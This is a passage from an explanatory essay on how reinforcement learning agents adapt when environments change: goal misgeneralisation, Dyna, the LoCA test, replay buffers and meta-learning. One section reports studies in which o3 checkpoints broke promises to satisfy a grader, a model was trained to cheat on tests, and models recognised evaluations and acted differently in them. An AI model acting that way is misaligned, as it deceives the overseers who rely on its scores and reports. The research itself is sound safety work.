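
The same essay gives reasons why an agent might not seek reward. Training may be too narrow or too short to favour that general strategy, and many current models never try the shortcuts that would earn more reward. An agent could also seek reward only as a means to some long-term goal, and in training it would look the same as one that seeks reward for its own sake.

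The two views make different predictions about what happens after a change:

| Change | Agent with reinforced dispositions | Agent that seeks reward |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that the reward now goes to something else | Continues until retrained | Switches without retraining |
| It can get reward without doing the task | Mostly does the task | Takes the reward |
| Nobody is grading it any more | Continues | Unclear |

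The last entry is uncertain because reward is no longer defined. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that such an agent might act as if it were still in training, since it could not rule that out. To test the second prediction, the paper proposes an "honest test", which truthfully offers an agent control of its own reward in an isolated setting, though the agent may not believe the offer.

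### Language models and their graders

Testing the first prediction is much like outcome devaluation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built such a test for language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader, the automatic process that scores the model's output, as rewarding task completion above honesty, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

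The models tested were versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In a set of 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on matters of style, but how they weighed other authorities against each other changed little.

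This is good evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes a grader rewards, which a fixed set of habits would not explain. It does not settle the dispute with Turner, because breaking the promise got the model both reward and a completed task, so it never had to choose between them. The results also don't show how often the released o3, which did have safety training, would behave like this.

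Højmark and colleagues ran a related comparison with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. By their measure, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests. Varied training may not remove this tendency to act on beliefs about the grader. Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, but an agent that correctly predicts the grader earns full reward wherever the coin is. Training could penalise such an agent only when it misjudges the grader.

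Other language models keep a rewarded behaviour with no sign that they are thinking about reward. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case similar to CoinRun, in which a model was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was A. It learned to choose by position instead of content, which fails when the correct answer is in another position. The paper also measures how often the model's written reasoning supports the correct answer while the model selects the rewarded letter. In such cases, the model can evidently still work out the answer, so a low score would understate its skill.

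### Measuring skill and outcome separately

An owner can tell the two failures apart with a test that measures skill regardless of whether the policy achieves the intended outcome. Suppose a robot has learned to bring parcels to a packing table that always stood by the east door.

1. List the outcomes that coincided in training. Here the robot may be heading for the table, the door or the east end of the building.
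2. Separate them in a test. Move the table and leave the floor, shelves and obstacles alone, so that the robot has no other reason to fail. Then repeat the test with the actual changes expected in deployment.
3. Measure skill by counting collisions, dropped parcels and runs in which the robot gets stuck. A completed trip counts as skilful wherever it ends.
4. Measure how often the robot reaches the table and how often it reaches each rival destination. Compare these rates with those of a robot that cannot detect the table, to allow for lucky arrivals.
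5. If the robot is skilful but misses the table, give a copy a little training with the table in different places. If it learns quickly, it had the necessary abilities and the failure also meets Shah and colleagues' definition.

| Skill | Reaches table | Reaches a rival destination | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rarely | Rarely | Breakdown |
| High | Rarely | Often | Goal misgeneralisation |
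| High | Rarely | Rarely | A rival goal missing from the list |
| High | Often | Rarely | No failure found |

Some agents will break down in some runs and competently pursue the wrong outcome in others, so the owner should record each run separately and not just compare averages. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted a run as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent missed the coin and still reached the end of the level, which excluded runs where it died or got stuck. Recording how far the player climbed in each run could similarly help explain the near-zero scores in HackAtari's version of Kangaroo without monkeys.

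If an agent might model its graders, the owner should also vary what the agent believes they reward, preferably without stating it in the prompt, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a stated preference as a test and chose accordingly. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* warns that even an agent that doesn't recognise tests may have learned one behaviour for settings that resemble its evaluations and another for the rest. The owner should therefore make the test as similar to real use as possible, and keep recording skill and outcome separately once the agent is in use.

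## Planning at the moment of action

When an agent has the right goal but its usual actions no longer achieve it, an obvious remedy is to have it work out the consequences of its options each time it acts. A change in one place should then need only one correction to its world model. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman) gives the example of a blocked route. A planner changes only the part of its model that describes that route, and the correction can alter its choices everywhere when it next computes values.

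People can re-plan when their usual route is blocked, at least under favourable conditions. In *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017) had participants move through a grid of 28 squares with hidden walls and losses. After 120 practice trials, mostly between random pairs of squares, and a round of test trials, the experimenters began to block the best route about a third of the time. In the first experiment, the best detour was longer than another open route but led to smaller losses. Seventeen of the 19 participants took it on at least 10 of the 13 blocked trials. In a second experiment with more routes, 27 of 36 participants found the best detour, seven took the next best, and two did not re-plan.

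The start and goal stayed the same on these trials, so some participants may have found the detour once and then stored it. When the experimenters varied both, five of 32 people could still find the best open routes but not the best detours. The participants also knew that an accident might block a route and had already explored the rest of the grid, two advantages that a deployed agent may lack.

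### Dyna and two mazes

Dyna, which Sutton (1990) described in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, is a simple way to spread a correction through an agent's stored values. Its best-known version, Dyna-Q, repeats four steps:

1. Look up the stored action values for the current state and take the action with the highest value, apart from an occasional random action.
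2. Observe the reward and the next state, and update the stored value by temporal-difference learning.
3. Record in the world model that this action in this state led to this reward and this next state.
4. Pick a state visited earlier and an action taken there, look up the predicted result, and update the stored value as if it had just happened. Do this many times before acting again.

Suppose the agent finds that the last door before the goal is locked. Step 3 corrects one entry in the model. When step 4 next picks that door, the door's value falls. When step 4 then picks the room in front of the door, the value of heading for the door from that room falls too, and the reductions spread back to the start in the same way.

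Sutton and Barto's textbook describes how Dyna agents behave in two mazes that change partway through, and *Worksheet 9* (2019), a set of course exercises, reproduces the results. In both mazes, a wall separates the start from the goal. In the blocking maze, the wall has a gap at one end for the first 1,000 steps. That gap then closes and another opens at the far end, which makes the route longer. Dyna-Q's model is now too optimistic, so the agent walks to the old gap, finds it closed and corrects the model. It earns no reward for a while as it wanders along the wall, but eventually it finds the new gap.

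In the shortcut maze, the agent starts with only a long route. After 3,000 steps, a gap in the wall opens a much shorter route, while the old one stays open. Dyna-Q keeps taking the old route because its model still has a wall where the gap is, and nothing it encounters on that route contradicts the model. More planning doesn't help, because this kind of planning converges on the best policy for the model (McGill University lecture slides, 2022), which here is the best route through the old maze.

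The agent is also unlikely to find the shortcut through random actions. If it explores on one step in ten, choosing at random among four directions, it has a 0.025 chance of taking a particular exploratory step. The chance of taking ten such steps in a row is about one in ten quadrillion.

A variant called Dyna-Q+ solves this by adding a bonus to the rewards in step 4:

r + κ √τ

Here τ (tau) is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and κ (kappa) is a small constant. With κ at 0.001, the bonus is 0.03 after 1,000 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. Since the bonus spreads through the stored values like any other reward, the agent eventually goes all the way to the wall to check it and finds the gap. Dyna-Q+ also did better in the blocking maze, even before the change, probably because the bonus helped it find the first route sooner. In a maze that never changes,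 though, these checks waste steps.

### The local change adaptation test

The mazes test two abilities at once, discovering the change and adjusting behaviour to it. In 2020 Van Seijen and colleagues introduced the local change adaptation (LoCA) test for the second ability. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues revised it in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022).

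The environment has two exits, T1 and T2, with the same rewards as the two exits in the earlier section on the cost of a change. A zone with a one-way boundary surrounds T1. Once the agent enters the zone, it cannot leave without ending the run.

| Phase | T1 pays | T2 pays | Where training runs start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only inside the zone around T1 |
| 3 (optional) | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

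The agent gets no signal when a new phase begins. Periodically, the experimenters freeze its learning, start it from places throughout the environment, and compare its average return with that of the best policy. An agent passes if it comes close to the best return in Phase 1 and also, after enough training, in Phase 2. It fails if it does so only in Phase 1. If it never masters Phase 1, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 shows whether an agent that failed could learn the new task at all, since some agents reduce their exploration or step size over time until they can hardly learn anything.

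The one-way zone makes the test resemble outcome devaluation, because the agent learns that T1 now gives little reward but has no chance to practise the route to T2. With a discount of 0.9, an agent in Phase 1 should head for T1 unless T2 is at least seven steps closer. In Phase 2 it should head for T2 unless T1 is at least seven steps closer or the agent is already in the zone. The best action therefore changes wherever the distances to the two exits differ by six steps or fewer, even far from T1.

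The 2020 version measured performance only in Phase 3, as the share of runs in which the agent reached the better exit within a time limit. Wan and colleagues changed this because almost any learner improves once it can practise everywhere, and because chance can take even a perfect agent to the wrong exit. MuZero, an agent that searches ahead with a learned model and had done very well on Atari games, failed the 2020 version.

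Wan and colleagues gave the revised test to PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from images. The agents controlled a simulated two-jointed arm and earned reward for keeping its tip on one of two targets. Both learned the task in Phase 1 and failed in Phase 2. DreamerV2 uses its world model to train a policy in advance, so its behaviour is cached. But PlaNet searches through its model's predictions when it acts, so planning at the moment of action was not enough to pass.

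### Four ways to fail

Wan and colleagues first looked for causes in a small grid, using three simple planners without neural networks. All three learned a world model and did about equally well in Phase 1, but only one passed. That planner predicted one step at a time and updated the values of states picked at random from the whole grid, much like step 4 of Dyna-Q.

**Values updated only where the agent has been.** One of the failed planners updated only the value of the state it was in. During Phase 2 that meant states inside the zone, so the values outside still reflected T1's old reward of 4. The planner looked one step ahead before each move and relied on its stored values for everything beyond that. In tests it mostly moved back and forth and collected no reward. It probably turned back at the boundary, where its lookahead reached the zone's new, lower values, and then followed the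 old values towards T1 again. A model-free learner did better because it went straight to T1 and collected the reward of 1. Wan and colleagues believe this failure partly explains MuZero's result, since MuZero also updates its values using only the states it has visited.

**Predictions based on the old policy.** The other failed planner predicted where it would be after two steps, given its current state and its next action. The second action was not part of the input, so the model learned to predict the result of whatever the agent usually did second. Suppose the agent is one step from a junction where it has always turned towards T1. The model then predicts that stepping forward leads towards T1. The agent could also step forward and then turn towards T2, but the model doesn't represent that option.

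**Old data that interferes with new data.** The other two failures affect neural-network world models, which usually train on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. A large buffer still holds many samples from Phase 1 in which T1 gives a reward of 4. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment in which DreamerV2 still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of Phase 2. The true reward was 1, and a prediction of 2.5 is enough to make T1 look better than T2.

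**Forgetting what has not changed.** A smaller buffer soon loses the misleading samples, but it also loses useful ones from the rest of the environment. This causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses earlier abilities as it trains on new data. When Wan and colleagues emptied the buffer at the start of Phase 2 and added 50 runs of random behaviour, DreamerV2 learned the correct reward for T1, but its predictions became wrong everywhere else, including the reward for T2.

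A large buffer thus leads to interference and a small one to forgetting. Wan and colleagues avoided both with a version of Dyna that used a linear model. Each of the model's input features covered only a small part of the environment, so a correction in one place hardly affected the others. They also had to make Dyna plan from states it had visited, because the original method planned from artificial ones. The modified method came close to the best possible return in a task where a car has to climb a hill, but a neural-network version of it failed.

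### Repairing the world model

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed which samples the agent discards. An ordinary replay buffer drops its oldest sample when full. Once the neighbourhood of a new sample holds a set number of samples, their buffer drops the oldest one in that neighbourhood. New experience around T1 therefore replaces only old experience around T1.

The agent must first learn which states are neighbours. It explores at random and trains a separate network to place two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other, and further apart otherwise. With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all passed the test. In the car task, the buffer held about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

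In a small grid, two agents with large ordinary buffers also came close to the best return in Phase 2, but then got worse. For a while, their buffers held enough new samples to correct T1 and enough old ones to remember T2. As more old samples dropped out, the agents forgot the rest of the grid. Someone who tested them only once, when their return was near its best, would have wrongly concluded that they could adapt.

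In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) split the world model into parts instead. Their agent grouped states by reward, which in the LoCA test gave one group for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. When a classifier detected a reward that didn't fit what the agent had seen before, the agent deleted that group's old samples and retrained only the part of the model that predicted the group's reward. With this change, PlaNet and Dreamer passed the test and adapted faster than with the local-forgetting buffer, using about as much memory and time as the unmodified agents.

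These agents also passed a version of the test with noisy rewards, and another in which the zone around T1 became slippery. The slippery version is weak evidence that they can cope with changed dynamics. In Phase 2 the agents updated only one reward predictor in their model, so they could not have learned that the floor was slippery, and they didn't need to, because the slippery zone doesn't affect the best route to T2. Grouping states by reward also suits this test unusually well, because the test changes the reward in one place.

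The third repair is the curiosity-driven replay that helped an agent notice a magenta ball in Kauvar and colleagues' experiment. It gives each stored experience a priority:

c βᵛ + (|error| + ε)ᵅ

Here v is the number of times the agent has trained on the experience, and the error measures how badly the world model predicts it. The constants c, β, ε and α set how much each part counts. With the values Kauvar and colleagues used, the first term starts at 10,000 and falls to about 280 after ten replays. The agent therefore trains most on experiences that are new or badly predicted.

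In three control tasks, the researchers restricted how a simulated machine could move for 500,000 steps, then removed the restriction. After another 250,000 steps, DreamerV2 averaged a return of 508 with curious replay and 121 without it. In the survival game Crafter, where new tools keep making new actions possible, curious replay raised DreamerV3's score from 14.5 to 19.4 per cent. People score about 50 per cent. Curious replay did not make the agents forget more than usual.

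However, Kauvar and colleagues note that they did not design the method for changes in reward like those in LoCA. It might even make interference worse in LoCA. Once the model had begun to learn that T1 gave a reward of 1, it would make large errors on the old samples in which T1 gave a reward of 4, and the agent would replay those samples more often.

Alver and colleagues found in 2024 that PlaNet and Dreamer still failed without repairs, so progress in these agents' general performance had not solved the problem by itself. This finding does not show how the most recent agents would do. With repairs, neural-network world models have passed, but only in small tasks. In the arm task, for example, reaching a target takes about 25 actions. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues expect their buffer to need changes if the dynamics change, because states that were neighbours may no longer be.

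### When a stored answer is better

Even with an accurate world model, planning takes time and can introduce errors. In a large environment, an agent can't follow every branch, so it has to leave some out or approximate their value. Daw and colleagues treat the resulting error as noise that builds up with each step of search. Cached values avoid this noise but take more experience to learn.

One proposal is that the brain estimates how uncertain an action's planned and cached values are, then uses the less uncertain one. Suppose the cached value has an error variance of 0.025, and the planned value has an error variance of 0.01 from gaps in the world model plus 0.01 for each step of search. One step from the reward, the planned value has a variance of 0.02, so the brain uses it. Two steps away, its variance is 0.03, so the brain uses the cached value.

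In the simulations, both methods started equally uncertain, and planning became more reliable first because it made better use of limited experience. After long training, the cached value was more reliable for pressing the lever, while planning remained more reliable for entering the magazine, which needs one fewer step of search. This matches the behaviour of rats that keep pressing for food they no longer want but are less willing to collect it. The theory also implies that frequent change should favour planning, because it leaves less relevant experience for learning cached values.

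Choosing by uncertainty does not protect an agent from a change it has not yet experienced. After hundreds of consistent rewards, the lever's cached value has low variance, and devaluing the pellets away from the lever doesn't raise that variance, which is why the simulated rats kept pressing.

Later accounts weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. Kool and colleagues measured the benefits in two versions of the two-step task. In simulations of the original version, agents that planned more did not earn more, and among 197 people the amount of planning was not significantly correlated with earnings. They then designed a version in which planning increases earnings, partly by making the transitions certain and the rewards more informative. In that version, the correlation between planning and earnings was 0.55 among 184 people.

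Next, they multiplied the rewards by five on some trials and told participants the stakes before each choice. People planned more on the high-stakes trials in the new version but not in the original. This suggests that people plan more when planning is likely to earn them more. If high stakes simply made people think harder, the effect should have appeared in both versions. Uncertainty alone also does not explain the result, because larger rewards do not make either method more accurate.

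Two other models also weigh the benefits of planning against its drawbacks. Keramati and colleagues compare the expected benefit of better information with the reward an agent could have earned while thinking, and Pezzulo and colleagues compare it with a fixed penalty for planning. Kool and colleagues object that working out whether planning is worthwhile can itself take a lot of planning. They suggest that people instead learn from experience how much reward each method earns in a given task, then subtract a fixed penalty for planning.

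This avoids the endless chain of calculations, but it turns the decision whether to plan into a cached response. An agent that learned in a stable environment that planning is a waste of time may not start planning when the environment changes. The grebes that relied on last year's results had a similar problem.

### Agents that learn when to plan

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained agents to choose between planning and reacting. Each agent had a reactive policy, which responded immediately, and a planner that could look a short, medium or long way ahead. The reactive policy was trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks and had no training on the other half. A third component, trained by reward, decided which to use.

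Every action took one unit of time, and planning took another half unit for each step of the plan. A ten-step plan therefore took 5 units to compute and 10 to carry out. The component that chose between the methods received only the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, a measure of the reactive policy's uncertainty, and a short history of all three. The reactive policy consisted of four networks, and the uncertainty measure reflected how uncertain their outputs were or how much those outputs differed.

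The table shows the average cost of reaching the goal, so lower numbers are better.

| Task | Learned choice | Always react | Best fixed planning depth | Reactive share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push boxes onto targets | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 (medium) | 44% |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 (medium) | 24% |
| Move a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 (long) | 77% |
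| Cross a maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 (long) | 51% |
| Steer to a goal | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 (short) | 20% |

The learned choice beat every fixed strategy, though only narrowly in two tasks. It gained most in the box and robot-arm tasks. A bad push can make the box task impossible, so reacting at the wrong moment is especially harmful there. Without the uncertainty measure, the cost on the box task rose from 24.3 to 73.9, and without the history it rose to 110.7.

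The agents planned less as the penalty for planning increased. They also planned less when their actions sometimes went wrong, because they carried out each plan to the end without checking it, so errors built up. In three tasks, Labiosa and Hanna let the reactive policy keep learning from the planner's actions. As the policy improved, the agents used it more and eventually stopped planning. If the tasks later changed, the agents would have only cached behaviour to rely on.

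The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn to plan in unfamiliar situations. It doesn't test what happens when a familiar situation has changed, because the planner always had a perfect world model. The uncertainty measure might not help in that case. If a goal moved but the reactive policy's input stayed the same, the four networks could confidently agree on the old action, and the agent might not plan. Labiosa and Hanna suggest testing whether their method can follow a reactive policy that gets worse, which would be closer to this problem.

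### When planning helps

Planning can help a deployed agent cope with a change if four conditions hold, and the owner can test each separately. Suppose a warehouse robot must adapt to changes in its routes and in the value of its deliveries.

1. **The robot notices the change.** Block its usual aisle in one test and open a shorter one in another. A robot that finds a detour in the first test may still miss the shortcut in the second, as Dyna-Q did. If it does, it needs either a reason to check old assumptions or a message telling it what has changed.
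2. **It can correct its world model locally.** Lower the value of deliveries to one loading bay and let the robot learn this there. Then compare its predictions for that bay, and for bays it hasn't visited recently, with the true values. If the robot plans inside a single network, as the Sokoban agents did, there may be no separate model to inspect, and the owner will have to rely on its behaviour.
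3. **The correction reaches distant decisions.** Freeze the robot's learning, start it far from the changed bay, and see whether it now sets off towards a better one. Repeat the test after more training, since an agent can pass and later forget.
4. **The objective is still right.** Give the robot accurate information about the new conditions and check what it tries to achieve with it. If it still pursues the wrong outcome, like the planner that collects keys and avoids chests, a better world model won't help.

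## Training on varied environments

The agents whose performance collapsed in the HackAtari games had each trained on a single version of a single game. Nothing in that training rewarded them for noticing which version they were playing, so they may have failed because their training was narrow, not because they lacked a planner. An agent that trains in thousands of environments with different rewards, dynamics and layouts has practised dealing with differences like those it meets when an environment changes. It doesn't have to search before it acts or repair a world model while in use, which DreamerV2 and PlaNet failed to do in the LoCA test.

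Human learning offers some support for this view. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, point out that learning to drive takes long practice, but an experienced driver needs only a handful of tries to adjust to an unfamiliar car's steering and brakes. The strongest version of the view is that a policy trained with enough variety needs neither a separate planner nor further updates.

### Randomising the simulator

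The simplest way to add variety is domain randomisation. At the start of each run, the simulator draws settings such as a robot's mass or the friction of the floor from ranges the designer chose. Training adjusts the policy to increase its average return over the draws. The designer hopes that the real environment falls within these ranges.

A policy without memory has to respond to the same observation in the same way in every environment. Eschmann and colleagues explain how this affects quadrotors, which are drones with four propellers. In some positions, a weak drone must break off its task to avoid a crash, while a powerful one could safely carry on. If the policy can't tell which drone it is flying, it has to break off the task with either one, so it flies the powerful drone too cautiously.

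### How a fixed policy can adapt

Memory removes the need for this compromise, because the policy can infer from earlier results which environment it is in. Suppose an agent trains in simulated buildings with two exits. The second exit always gives a reward of 3. The first gives 4 in nine buildings out of ten and 0 in the rest, and all the buildings look the same. The agent makes ten runs in each building and keeps its memory from one run to the next.

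It needs to remember only one number, m, which starts at 0. After each run to the first exit, which pays r, the network sets

m ← r − 3

It sends the agent to the first exit if m is at least 0, and to the second otherwise.

In most buildings, the first run gives a reward of 4, m becomes 1, and the agent keeps using the first exit. In the others, the first run gives no reward, m becomes −3, and the agent uses the second exit for the remaining nine runs. If the first exit stops giving a reward on the sixth run, the agent switches on the seventh. The cached learner in the section on the cost of a change took 56 runs to make a similar switch. This is in-context adaptation, because only the contents of the network's memory change, while its parameters (the 3 in the update and the threshold of 0) stay the same.

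Training that produces such policies is known as meta-reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from reward how to learn from reward. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, use a version with four steps:

1. Draw an environment at random.
2. Let the policy make several attempts in it, resetting the environment after each one but keeping the policy's memory.
3. Add up the discounted reward from all the attempts.
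4. Adjust the policy's parameters to increase this total, and draw another environment.

Because the policy is scored on its total across attempts, a poor first attempt can be worthwhile if it reveals something that improves later ones. Scoring each attempt separately would not reward this kind of experimentation.

### Training for the worst case

A policy can perform well on average and still fail badly in a rare environment. Robust training therefore aims for the policy with the highest performance in its worst environment. The table compares three policies over ten runs in the buildings above.

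| Policy | First exit pays 4 | First exit pays 0 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the first exit | 40 | 0 | 36 | 30 |
| Always take the second exit | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Try the first exit once, then choose | 40 | 27 | 38.7 | 3 |

Training for the average favours the policy that experiments, while training for the worst case favours always taking the second exit, because that guarantees 30 instead of 27. That policy scores 3 more than experimenting in one building out of ten, but 10 less in each of the other nine.

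A less cautious alternative is to minimise the largest regret, which again favours the policy that experiments. This also works better when no policy can succeed in some environments. If one building had no working exit, every policy would have a worst-case return of zero, which would give no basis for choosing between them. Every policy would also have zero regret in that building, so the largest regret would still depend on how the policy performed in the other buildings.

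### From a robot hand to walking robots

In an early demonstration at OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019) trained policies entirely in simulation, using a method that kept generating harder environments. They then used the policies to solve a Rubik's cube with a real five-fingered robot hand. Policies with memory showed clear signs of learning during use.

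DeepMind applied the idea to games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a 3D environment where each task combines a game, a world and sometimes other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extended XLand with tasks that require experimentation, tool use or division of labour. The paper's agent, AdA, kept its memory when the environment reset between trials, as in the four steps above.

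By 2025, a very small network could do something similar on real drones. Eschmann and colleagues simulated 1,000 quadrotors with different masses, sizes and motors, and trained a separate policy to fly each one. They then trained a single recurrent network to imitate all 1,000 policies, without giving it any input that identified the drone. To imitate the right policy, the network had to infer the drone's properties from how the drone responded to commands.

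The resulting policy has 2,084 parameters. It flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining. On a fast figure-eight course, its average error on one small drone was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a policy trained specifically for that drone. It also stayed in control when the researchers replaced some of a drone's two-bladed propellers with three-bladed ones, although every drone in training had four identical propellers.

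Liu and colleagues trained LocoFormer, a policy that controls walking and wheeled robots, on about 100,000 randomly generated robots. Its memory covers up to 18 seconds, compared with a few hundred milliseconds for earlier walking policies. The researchers tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots not used in training. The scores show how far each robot got towards a random goal, with a maximum of 1.

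| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Given the robot's measurements, but with a short memory | 0.78 |
| Trained like LocoFormer, but with a simpler recurrent network | 0.37 |
| Trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 |

Training on varied environments is not enough by itself. The network that scored 0.37 had the same training as LocoFormer but benefited less from it.

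Liu and colleagues also damaged real robots. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. A wheeled robot started walking when its wheels locked, then went back to rolling when they were released. After the researchers cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before it began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first trial but walked steadily on its third.

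These are impressive examples of adaptation with fixed parameters, especially since the training included no three-legged robots, but they are individual demonstrations without success rates. Training LocoFormer also took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot, and people had to design the generator that produced the training robots. An owner whose agent handles insurance claims or schedules trains may have no simulator to randomise.

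### Preparing for new rewards

Behavioural foundation models prepare an agent for many rewards in one environment. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe how they work:

1. Collect records of movement through the environment, with no rewards attached.
2. Learn a list of features φ(s) that describes each state s in a few hundred numbers or fewer.
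3. Treat every set of weights z on these features as a possible reward, and train a family of policies that covers all of them.
4. When someone specifies an actual reward r(s), find the weights for which φ(s)·z comes closest to r(s), and use the policy for those weights.

The model also stores the expected discounted sum of features under each policy, and multiplies this by z to get the policy's value under the new reward. Like the successor representation in the first section, it can therefore adapt immediately to new rewards but not to new dynamics.

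Even when the dynamics have not changed, the policy chosen in step 4 is often not the best available. The features may leave out something the reward depends on, or the records may contain few of the rewarded states. Sikchi and colleagues kept the policy network fixed and let the agent try different weights, guided by the rewards it received. This improved performance by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of episodes. In one humanoid movement task, the return rose from 48 to 247 after ten episodes. The models had thus already learned better behaviours than step 4 retrieved, but the agent needed real experience with the new reward to find them.

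### Leaving room to adapt

Many agents train on a fixed record of past behaviour, which is known as offline reinforcement learning. The usual, conservative approach treats actions missing from the record as bad. *Conservative Value Priors* (Valdettaro, Li and Faisal, 2026) still holds that the data should support what the policy does, since estimates for untried actions tend to be too optimistic.

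Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Deployable Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this goal is incomplete when the policy will later gain its own experience. *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* (2026), an essay based on their paper, explains that if training reduces the probability of an action almost to zero, the agent will never try it and so cannot learn from later experience that it was good.

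The proposed remedy resembles domain randomisation, except that the variety comes from gaps in the data. Developers train several models that all fit the data but make different predictions about whatever it leaves out. They then train a policy with memory to do well on average across these models. The essay illustrates this with two slot machines and 100 plays, where the data covers only one machine.

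Suppose the known machine pays 1 half the time, and the unknown machine's chance of paying 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Over 100 plays, a conservative policy that never tries the unknown machine earns 50 on average. A policy that plays the unknown machine ten times and then sticks with whichever machine looks better earns about 60. If the unknown machine never pays, the second policy earns about 5 less than the conservative one.

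According to the essay, conservatism is still right when a policy cannot adapt after deployment, or when trying something new could do serious harm, as in healthcare. The two approaches therefore suit different deployments. Leaving a policy free to experiment is no help if it has no memory and will be frozen, because it can't use what it finds.

### Whether adaptive policies contain world models

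Several theorems suggest that when varied training succeeds, the policy has learned a world model, even though such training looks like an alternative to one. Richens and Everitt proved the first in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They consider an agent that must choose well after the environment changes, without retraining. A change can fix the value of any variable, transform it by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, or be a random mixture of such changes.

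If the agent's regret is at most δ under every change of this kind, then in almost all environments an observer who sees only its choices can work out an approximate causal model. This model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. For small δ, the error in these probabilities is at most proportional to δ, and at zero regret the model is exact. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low.

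The proof depends on finding the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a robot chooses between two gears. The fast gear earns 10 on a dry floor and nothing on a wet one, while the slow gear earns 6 on either. The observer knows these rewards and wants to find p, the probability that the floor is wet when the heating is off.

The observer presents the robot with a mixture of two changes. With probability q the heating is off, and otherwise someone has dried the floor. The fast gear then earns on average

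q × 10(1 − p) + (1 − q) × 10 = 10 − 10pq

The slow gear earns 6, so the best choice switches from fast to slow when pq = 0.4. If the robot switches at q = 0.5, p must be 0.8. If it never switches, the observer can use a mixture with a flooded floor instead. The observer can then repeat this with the heating on to get a second probability. If the two probabilities differ, the heating affects the floor. If the robot's regret could be as high as 0.5, it might switch too early or too late, so p could be between 0.7 and 0.9.

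The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the parts of the environment on which the reward depends. The robot's choice of gear, for example, doesn't make the floor wet. This assumption holds for an agent that classifies images, but not in most reinforcement learning, where actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but don't prove it. The theorem also requires low regret under a huge set of changes to every relevant variable, and an agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned less. The set doesn't include changes to the reward function.

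Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the state. Their agent receives goals made up of a sequence of steps, such as reaching one place and then another. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then use its choices to estimate the probability P of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

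√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps.

Here the observer offers the agent a bet. Suppose a robot's gripper sometimes drops a parcel. The robot can commit to picking up at most k parcels in ten attempts, or more than k. If it chooses "more than 6" over "at most 6", but "at most 7" over "more than 7", its choices imply a success rate of about 70 per cent.

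The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that always chooses the best immediate outcome, but the transition probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. They also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

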